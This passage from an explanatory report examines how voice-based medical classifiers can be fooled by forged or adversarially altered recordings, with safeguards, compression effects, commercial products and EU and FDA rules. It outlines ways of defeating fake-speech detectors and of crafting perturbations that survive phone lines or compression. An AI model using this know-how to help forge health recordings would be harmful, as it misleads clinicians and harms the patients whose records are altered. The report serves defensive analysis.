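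King describes fake-speech detectors that relied on stretches of perfect digital silence in the fakes. Researchers defeated them by adding noise or replacing the silence with the recorded sound of a quiet room. Others trained a filter to remove the traces that a particular speech generator leaves. Some detectors failed even without an attack, when a generator they had been trained to detect was retrained on different data or run with a different random seed.

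### Controlling how people record themselves

The simplest safeguard is to watch the person speak. If a nurse records a patient with the clinic's own microphone, nobody can submit an edited file, and a loudspeaker or voice converter would be hard to hide. Supervision over a video call is weaker because voice conversion can now work in real time, as King notes. Neither kind of supervision stops a person from acting ill. Supervision also removes the convenience of recording at home.

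For home recordings, an app could sign each file cryptographically as soon as the recording ends, so that any later change would invalidate the signature. This would reveal whether someone had altered a stranger's recording on its way to the clinic, but not whether someone had played converted speech into their own phone.

An app can make prepared files less useful by showing a random sentence and starting to record at once, because a file made earlier will contain the wrong words. But text-to-speech software can read out any sentence, which is how Romero and colleagues made their clones. A short time limit would stop slow software such as Zhu's Ling-Pros-GAN, but not a fast converter such as the McAdams method.

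Random sentences can't protect a test that consists only of a held "ah". They may also make the classifier less accurate if it was trained on a different task. A reasonable compromise is to record a fixed task for the classifier and a random sentence for the security check, without a break between them. The clinic could then check that the voice and background noise stay the same throughout.

Other liveness checks look for signs of a person at the microphone. One method detects the small pop that a puff of breath makes, but King observes that an attacker could add pops to a fake recording.

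A second recording on another day helps against ordinary mistakes. Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the clinic acts only if both recordings are positive. If errors on the two days were independent, the false-positive rate would fall from 10% to 1%, but sensitivity would also fall, from 90% to 81%. In practice, some errors will repeat because the speaker's age and usually the phone stay the same.

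Asking for a second recording also protects people whose recordings someone else has altered, because the attacker would have to intercept both. It does little against a speaker who fakes his own illness, because he can run the same software twice. Limiting the number of submissions matters more in that case.

Finally, the program can withhold a result if the recording contains a loud hum, if the volume is so high that the peaks are cut off (clipped), or if the classifier's score is close to the threshold. Checks for hum and clipping would probably catch the Cagliari group's strongest tones. Withholding borderline results would stop only weak gradient attacks, because an attacker can keep adjusting the perturbation until the score is far above the threshold.

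Refusing recordings also has drawbacks. Yadav and colleagues' detectors flagged most of the stuttered clips, so a clinic that refused every flagged clip would have turned away most speech with a stutter. Researchers should publish refusal rates separately for patients and healthy speakers, because a classifier can appear accurate by refusing the difficult cases. After a refusal, the speaker should make a new recording, preferably under supervision, and a doctor still needs to confirm any positive result by examining the patient.

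### Alterations that protect privacy

Some people may have good reasons to alter a medical recording. *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation*, for example, describes a method for hiding patients' words from eavesdroppers. The method uses projected gradient descent, which attackers also use, and concentrates the perturbation around the words that carry the most meaning. A second step adds noise to the features computed from the recording to hide the speaker's identity.

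The researchers tested the method on 552 recordings from the Pitt corpus. Whisper, a speech recognition program, made as many errors as there were words in the original transcripts. The F1 score for dementia detection fell only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.79.

The evidence that the method hides the speaker's identity is weaker. Software for checking identity had an equal error rate of 53% on the original recordings and 54% on the altered ones, so it was no better than guessing even before the alteration. The method also altered recordings of people with dementia more strongly, adding a perturbation with almost 15 times the energy of the speech, compared with about 5 times for healthy speakers. A classifier could therefore have distinguished the two groups partly by how strongly their recordings were altered instead of by how they spoke.

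A fraud detector would have good grounds to flag these recordings, since someone deliberately altered them with an attacker's technique. But the alterations were meant to protect privacy, and most of the diagnoses were still correct. The method is experimental, and there is no sign that patients use it yet. However, people may also disguise their voices with anonymisation software like Zhu's, or use a phone that suppresses noise without their knowing. A clinic that finds an altered recording should therefore ask how it was made before accusing anyone of fraud.

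## What the experiments show about systems in clinical use

Amiri and Kodrasi, like the Cagliari group, fed altered recordings directly into classifiers they had built themselves. A company's service receives recordings through a phone, a call or an upload form, any of which can change the sound before it reaches the classifier. Whether an attack would work on a product therefore depends partly on how the recording reaches the classifier, and the harm depends on what people do with the result.

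### Four ways in

An attacker could play an altered recording at a microphone, feed it into a call, upload it as a file, or substitute it for a recording that a clinic has stored. The table gives a rough idea of how much of the alteration would survive each route. Its entries are inferred from how the equipment works, because neither group sent its recordings through any of these routes.

| Way in | What happens to the sound | Faint perturbation | Added low tone | Lowered pitch or converted voice |
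|---|---|---|---|---|
| Played at a microphone | Loudspeaker, room and microphone distort it | Probably lost, unless calculated for the room | Weak from a small loudspeaker | Survives |
| Fed into a call | Call software compresses it and may suppress noise | Probably lost | Mostly lost on an ordinary phone line | Mostly survives |
| Uploaded as a file | Nothing, or a change of format | Survives if the format stays the same | Survives | Survives |
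| Swapped in storage | Usually nothing | Survives | Survives | Survives |

A faint perturbation is hardest to deliver through the microphone. Even in a quiet room, background noise of about 35 decibels would have a thousand times the energy of a perturbation 60 decibels below conversational speech, and echoes distort the perturbation further. Schwarzer and colleagues' attack still worked in simulated rooms, but it targeted noise-removal programs, not medical classifiers.

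If the attacker feeds the sound into a call digitally, it doesn't have to travel through a room. But a traditional phone line carries only about 300 to 3,400 hertz, and all five of the Cagliari group's tones were at 150 hertz or below. The line would remove them, except for any overtones that clipping had added. It would also remove the high frequencies, where Amiri and Kodrasi's perturbations had most of their energy. A lowered pitch would get through, because a voice at 150 hertz also has components at 300, 450 and 600 hertz, and the spacing between these still gives the pitch when the 150-hertz component is missing. Internet calls usually carry a wider range, so a low tone is more likely to get through, although noise suppression may remove a steady hum.

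Uploading a file is much easier for the attacker, but the file may still go through several conversions. *A Machine Learning Approach to Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* (Zahir, Yu and colleagues, June 2026) describes a research classifier whose recordings were made on a tablet in a hospital room. The tablet saved them as MP3 files, which the researchers converted to WAV. WAV files are normally uncompressed, but the conversion can't restore what the MP3 encoder discarded. An alteration therefore has to survive compression only if it is made before the MP3 stage. The program then resamples and trims the sound and shrinks its spectrograms to 128 by 128 pixels. An attacker with white-box access could include all these steps when calculating a perturbation.

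The same classifier also uses a score for how well a speech recognition program transcribes the speaker, because Parkinson's disease makes speech harder to understand. Adding this score raised average accuracy from 86.9% to 97.4%, but it could also give an attacker a second target. An attacker could try to make the transcription fail without altering the signs of disease in the recording. Researchers have studied attacks on speech recognition far more than attacks on medical classifiers, but nobody seems to have tried attacking a Parkinson's classifier through its transcription score.

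An attacker who replaces a stored recording with an altered one keeps every kind of alteration intact, but he first has to break into the clinic's system. Once inside, he could often change the diagnosis directly, without knowing any acoustics. A forged recording would help him mainly if the clinic planned to run the classifier again or a doctor might play the file.

### What compression changes

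The best evidence on file compression comes from Oreskovic, Kaufman and Fossat (2024), in *Impact of Audio Data Compression on Feature Extraction for Vocal Biomarker Detection*. They took 17,298 smartphone recordings of 505 people in India, all saying the same English sentences, and compressed them into three formats (MP3, M4A and WMA) at two bitrates with three conversion programs. They then compared each acoustic measure before and after compression, using measures they had chosen for earlier work on detecting type 2 diabetes.

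Only 134 of the resulting 756 comparisons (18%) showed no statistically significant change. Of these, 67 used FFmpeg, 59 used MediaHuman and 8 used WonderShare. File size probably explains much of this gap. At the nominal setting of 128 kilobits per second, WonderShare's MP3 files were a third the size of the other two programs' files, so it must have discarded more data.

These results are less bad for voice classifiers than they sound. Oreskovic and colleagues compared measures, not diagnoses, so we can't infer from their study how many labels compression would flip. With 17,298 pairs of recordings, a statistical test can detect a shift far too small to change a diagnosis. It can also miss large changes if compression raises a measure in half the recordings and lowers it equally in the other half.

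It does suggest which attacks would survive. Average pitch, the variation in pitch and one measure of jitter stayed stable under several of the conversions, while MFCCs were less stable than voice measures like these. An attack that flattens the pitch or makes the voice rougher should therefore lose little of its effect when a service compresses the file. A faint perturbation is much more likely to be removed, because MP3 and similar formats save space by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to hear. But some of it might remain, and an attacker who knew the format could try to calculate a perturbation that survives compression.

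The study included no altered recordings, no loudspeakers, and none of the real-time compression that phone and video calls use, which is often harsher. Someone could fill much of this gap with little effort by saving Amiri and Kodrasi's altered recordings as MP3 files and running the same two classifiers on them.

### Products in late 2026

Rodrigo and Duñabeitia wrote in *Listening to the Mind* (July 2025) that nobody was yet formally using vocal biomarkers in clinical or real-world practice. That is no longer quite true outside medicine, where at least one company sells health estimates based on ordinary conversation. In medicine, the products closest to routine use monitor people who already have a diagnosis.

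| Product | Condition | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HearO (Cordio Medical) | Heart failure | Monitoring known patients | Main trial reported in November 2026 |
| Vox (Noah Labs) | Heart failure | Detecting deterioration | FDA Breakthrough designation; EU certification under way in 2026 |
| Kintsugi Voice | Depression and anxiety | Screening during calls | Company closed; technology made public |
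| thymia | More than 30 signals, including symptoms of depression and type 2 diabetes | Estimates during conversations | On sale; still seeking approval as a medical device |

No one appears to have announced that the FDA, the American regulator, has cleared any of the four. This list does not cover the whole market.

HearO has the most detailed published results. Patients with heart failure record their voices every day in an app, and the software checks for changes that suggest fluid is building up. *Cordio HearO Voice Monitoring System Highly Sensitive, Predicts HF Events Days Early* (Abraham, 2026) describes a trial with 563 patients in the United States, Israel and Spain. The system warned of 52 of 76 first episodes of worsening heart failure (68.4% sensitivity), on average 24.6 days ahead.

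"Highly sensitive" is a generous description. The trial's goal was for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to reach 60%, but it reached only 58%. The system met its other goal, with 2.65 unexplained alerts per patient per year against a limit of 3. An alert counted as correct if an episode followed within 31 days. Random alerts at a rate of 2.65 per year would precede about 20% of episodes within that time, so the system's 68.4% sensitivity is well above chance but less impressive than it first seems.

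The attacks on Parkinson's and voice disorder classifiers provide little evidence about HearO, because it compares each patient's recordings with his own earlier ones. If someone lowered the pitch of every recording from the first day, the baseline would be lower too, and there might be no alert. To cause a false alarm, an attacker would have to start altering the recordings later. The patient would also already have heart failure, so the false alarm wouldn't be an induced false positive in the usual sense.

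Vox is at an earlier stage. In March 2026 Noah Labs (2026) announced that Vox had received the FDA's Breakthrough designation, which speeds up the review of promising devices but doesn't lower the standard of evidence or permit sales. Medical Device Network reported that the company expected EU approval by mid-2026, and there seems to have been no public confirmation since. The company has an approved product, Ark, but Tech.eu's *Noah Labs secures €3M to advance telemonitoring and voice diagnostics* (2025) describes Ark as telemonitoring software for heart failure and voice diagnosis as a separate project that the company was still exploring.

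Kintsugi's software was the closest to the depression classifiers that researchers have studied. Accounts conflict on how far it got with the FDA. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a summary of an advisory meeting that November, describes the company's application as upcoming. The application was to use the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device. Kintsugi's slides for the FDA mentioned a trial in its "De Novo submission". *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, states that Kintsugi spent four years and $16 million on regulatory work and never filed. None of these accounts describes a clearance.

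When the company closed, its founder and chief executive, Chang, announced in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter* that it was releasing its research and technology to the public. If the release includes the trained parameters, anyone can now attempt a white-box attack on a commercial depression classifier. Any product built on the same models without changes would be exposed to the same attacks. Researchers would also have their best opportunity so far to learn whether attacks that work on small laboratory models also work on a more mature one.

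Thymia shows that commercial use can come well before medical approval. Speechmatics and thymia's *AI can now understand health signals from 15 seconds of your voice* (2026) advertises estimates of stress, fatigue, depression symptoms, type 2 diabetes and driver impairment from natural speech. According to the release, the technology is already in use in the car industry, with applications in contact centres and telecoms. The only accuracy figure given is "over 85%", with no breakdown by condition or by false positives and missed cases. Estimating many signals at once also raises the chance of a false positive. If each of 30 signals had a false-positive rate of 5%, and the errors were independent, 79% of entirely healthy speakers would get at least one false positive.

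Regulators have cleared some medical software that analyses sound. In January 2026, eMurmur (2026) announced its third FDA clearance, for a program that detects heart murmurs in recordings from digital stethoscopes. The program analyses heart sounds rather than speech, so its clearance is not evidence either way on whether depression or Parkinson's disease can be detected by voice.

Neither Perelli's nor Amiri's group attacked a commercial product. How well such products would hold up is an open question, and outsiders can't easily test them. At the FDA's meeting, two speakers from MIT urged the agency to require interfaces through which independent researchers could test mental health software that uses generative AI. They had crisis situations in mind, not forged recordings, but the same interface would work for both. Attackers could use it too, so it would need a limit on the number of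 queries.

### What a positive result sets off

The developers mostly describe their results as prompts for a clinician. Kintsugi's software ran in the background of a telehealth visit or care call, analyzed about 20 seconds of speech, and then cued the clinician to explore further. A false cue might add a few minutes of questions. However, the company advertised the software as invisible to the patient, and patients can't correct a cue they don't know about.

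An alert from HearO could lead a doctor to increase a patient's diuretics, which remove fluid. This helps if fluid is building up but can cause dehydration if it isn't. Abraham argues that even the unexplained alerts are mostly valuable, because infections or kidney problems may have caused them. This reasoning doesn't apply to an alert that someone caused by altering the recording. The trial didn't test the consequences of alerts, because it was blinded and nobody acted on the results.

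How easily an examination corrects a false label depends on the disease. A doctor can check for a polyp or nodule by looking directly at the vocal folds (laryngoscopy), which is unpleasant but quick. Neither altering a recording nor faking symptoms can produce a growth there. For Parkinson's disease, a neurologist looks for slow movements that get smaller with repetition, together with stiffness or a tremor at rest. Someone without these signs wouldn't normally be diagnosed because of a voice recording, though a doctor might want to see them again in a year.

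Depression is different because the main test is a conversation. Kintsugi validated its software against a structured clinical interview, so doctors would judge the software's result by that interview. If someone else altered a person's recording, that person will usually deny the symptoms, and the interviewer will probably believe him. A person who forged his own recording to get sick pay can also claim to sleep badly and to have lost interest in everything. The interview is therefore a reasonable safeguard against forgery by someone else but a poor one against people who forge their own recordings, and a positive result from the software might even make their story more convincing.

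When an insurer or employer uses a voice classifier, there may be no medical examination to check the result. A program could automatically raise a premium or take a driver off a shift, and the person affected might never learn why. EU data protection law gives people a right to human review of many such decisions, but a reviewer who has only the recording and the score has little to check them against. There is no good evidence that insurers currently base decisions on voice classifiers. Driver monitoring is a more immediate concern, because thymia already offers to detect impairment.

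### Fifty forgers among ten thousand people

Suppose a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 people, 1% of whom are ill. It finds 80 of the 100 ill people and wrongly labels 990 of the 9,900 healthy people as diseased.

Now suppose that 50 of the healthy people submit altered recordings, and that the attack success rate is 75%. About 5 of the 50 would have received a false positive anyway. Of the other 45, the attack succeeds for about 34:

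50 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 33.75

| | No forgers | 50 forgers |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, labelled diseased | 80 | 80 |
| Ill, labelled healthy | 20 | 20 |
| Healthy, labelled diseased | 990 | about 1,024 |
| Healthy, labelled healthy | 8,910 | about 8,876 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 7.5% | 7.2% |

The programme's operators would be unlikely to notice the forgeries. Even without forgers, the number of false positives varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(9,900 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 30. An excess of 34 or more would occur in roughly one in eight programmes that had no forgers. It would take about 90 forgers to push the total two standard deviations above its expected value, and even then the cause could be a new model of phone.

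The doctors' workload would also hardly change, since they would examine about 1,104 people instead of 1,070. But for each forger, the chance of a positive result rises from 10% to 77.5%. That result puts a suspected disease on another person's record if the forger altered that person's recording, or gives him a document to show if he did it for money. Most of the harm is in individual cases like these, which the programme's statistics would not show clearly.

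Forgers are easier to spot if they cluster. If all 50 came from one workplace with 200 healthy participants, there would be about 54 false positives there instead of the expected 20, a difference of eight standard deviations. Comparing results by workplace, clinic or insurer would therefore catch some organised fraud that is not visible in the overall total, but it would not catch one person altering one recording.

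The 75% success rate is an assumption. Amiri and Kodrasi's white-box attack succeeded at least that often on speech in background noise, but it had direct digital access. If phone lines and compression cut the success rate to 20%, the same 50 people would add only 9 false positives.

HearO's ordinary alarms would similarly make forgeries hard to detect. At 2.65 unexplained alerts per patient each year, the 563 patients in the trial would produce about 1,490 annually, so a malicious relative who triggered one more would be very hard to identify.

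### What regulators require

The European Union has the most explicit rule. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against inputs designed to make the model err, including adversarial examples, which the Act mentions by name.

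Article 15 clearly covers an outsider who adds a calculated perturbation to a patient's file. It less clearly covers a patient who alters his own recording, because he is an authorised user, although his input may still be designed to make the model err. With voice conversion, a classifier that correctly reports hoarseness in the converted voice has arguably not erred. Article 15 also sets no maximum attack success rate, so much depends on technical standards, which are late.

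The rule doesn't yet apply to voice classifiers. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, whose publication on 24 July 2026 Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new dates:

- From 2 December 2027, the duties apply to systems for recruitment, managing workers, and setting prices in life and health insurance, among other uses.
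- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including medical devices.

For medical devices, the duties apply only if an independent body has to assess the device before sale, as it does for most software that helps to diagnose disease. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the new rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A voice classifier that went on sale in early 2028 might therefore never have to meet Article 15 if its maker left the design largely alone.

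The AI Act's overlap with medical device law adds uncertainty. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the Omnibus limits some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details. Device law requires manufacturers to manage information security risks, but it doesn't mention adversarial examples.

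Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work, with limited exceptions. The ban could cover software that estimates employees' stress from their voices. It probably doesn't cover fatigue detection, because the Act's recitals treat fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion. The Act's high-risk duties may not apply to consumer products that make no medical claims and serve none of the listed uses.

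The closest US counterpart to Article 15 is the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It lists model evasion, in which someone crafts inputs to cause a wrong output, among the threats manufacturers should consider. The FDA still called it a draft at its November 2025 meeting. Even final guidance only makes recommendations, and manufacturers may take other approaches.

At the same meeting, an FDA official listed the main risks of software that diagnoses mental illness: inaccurate results, misinterpretation, delayed detection of a crisis and inappropriate treatment. The summary doesn't mention deliberate manipulation, though a forged recording could cause most of these problems.

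The FDA reissued its final cybersecurity guidance in June 2025. Federal law backs part of it by requiring makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities and show reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The guidance also recommends checking that nobody has changed incoming data in transit or in storage. Like a signature added by the recording app, these checks would catch tampering on the way to the clinic or on its server, but not converted speech played into the phone.
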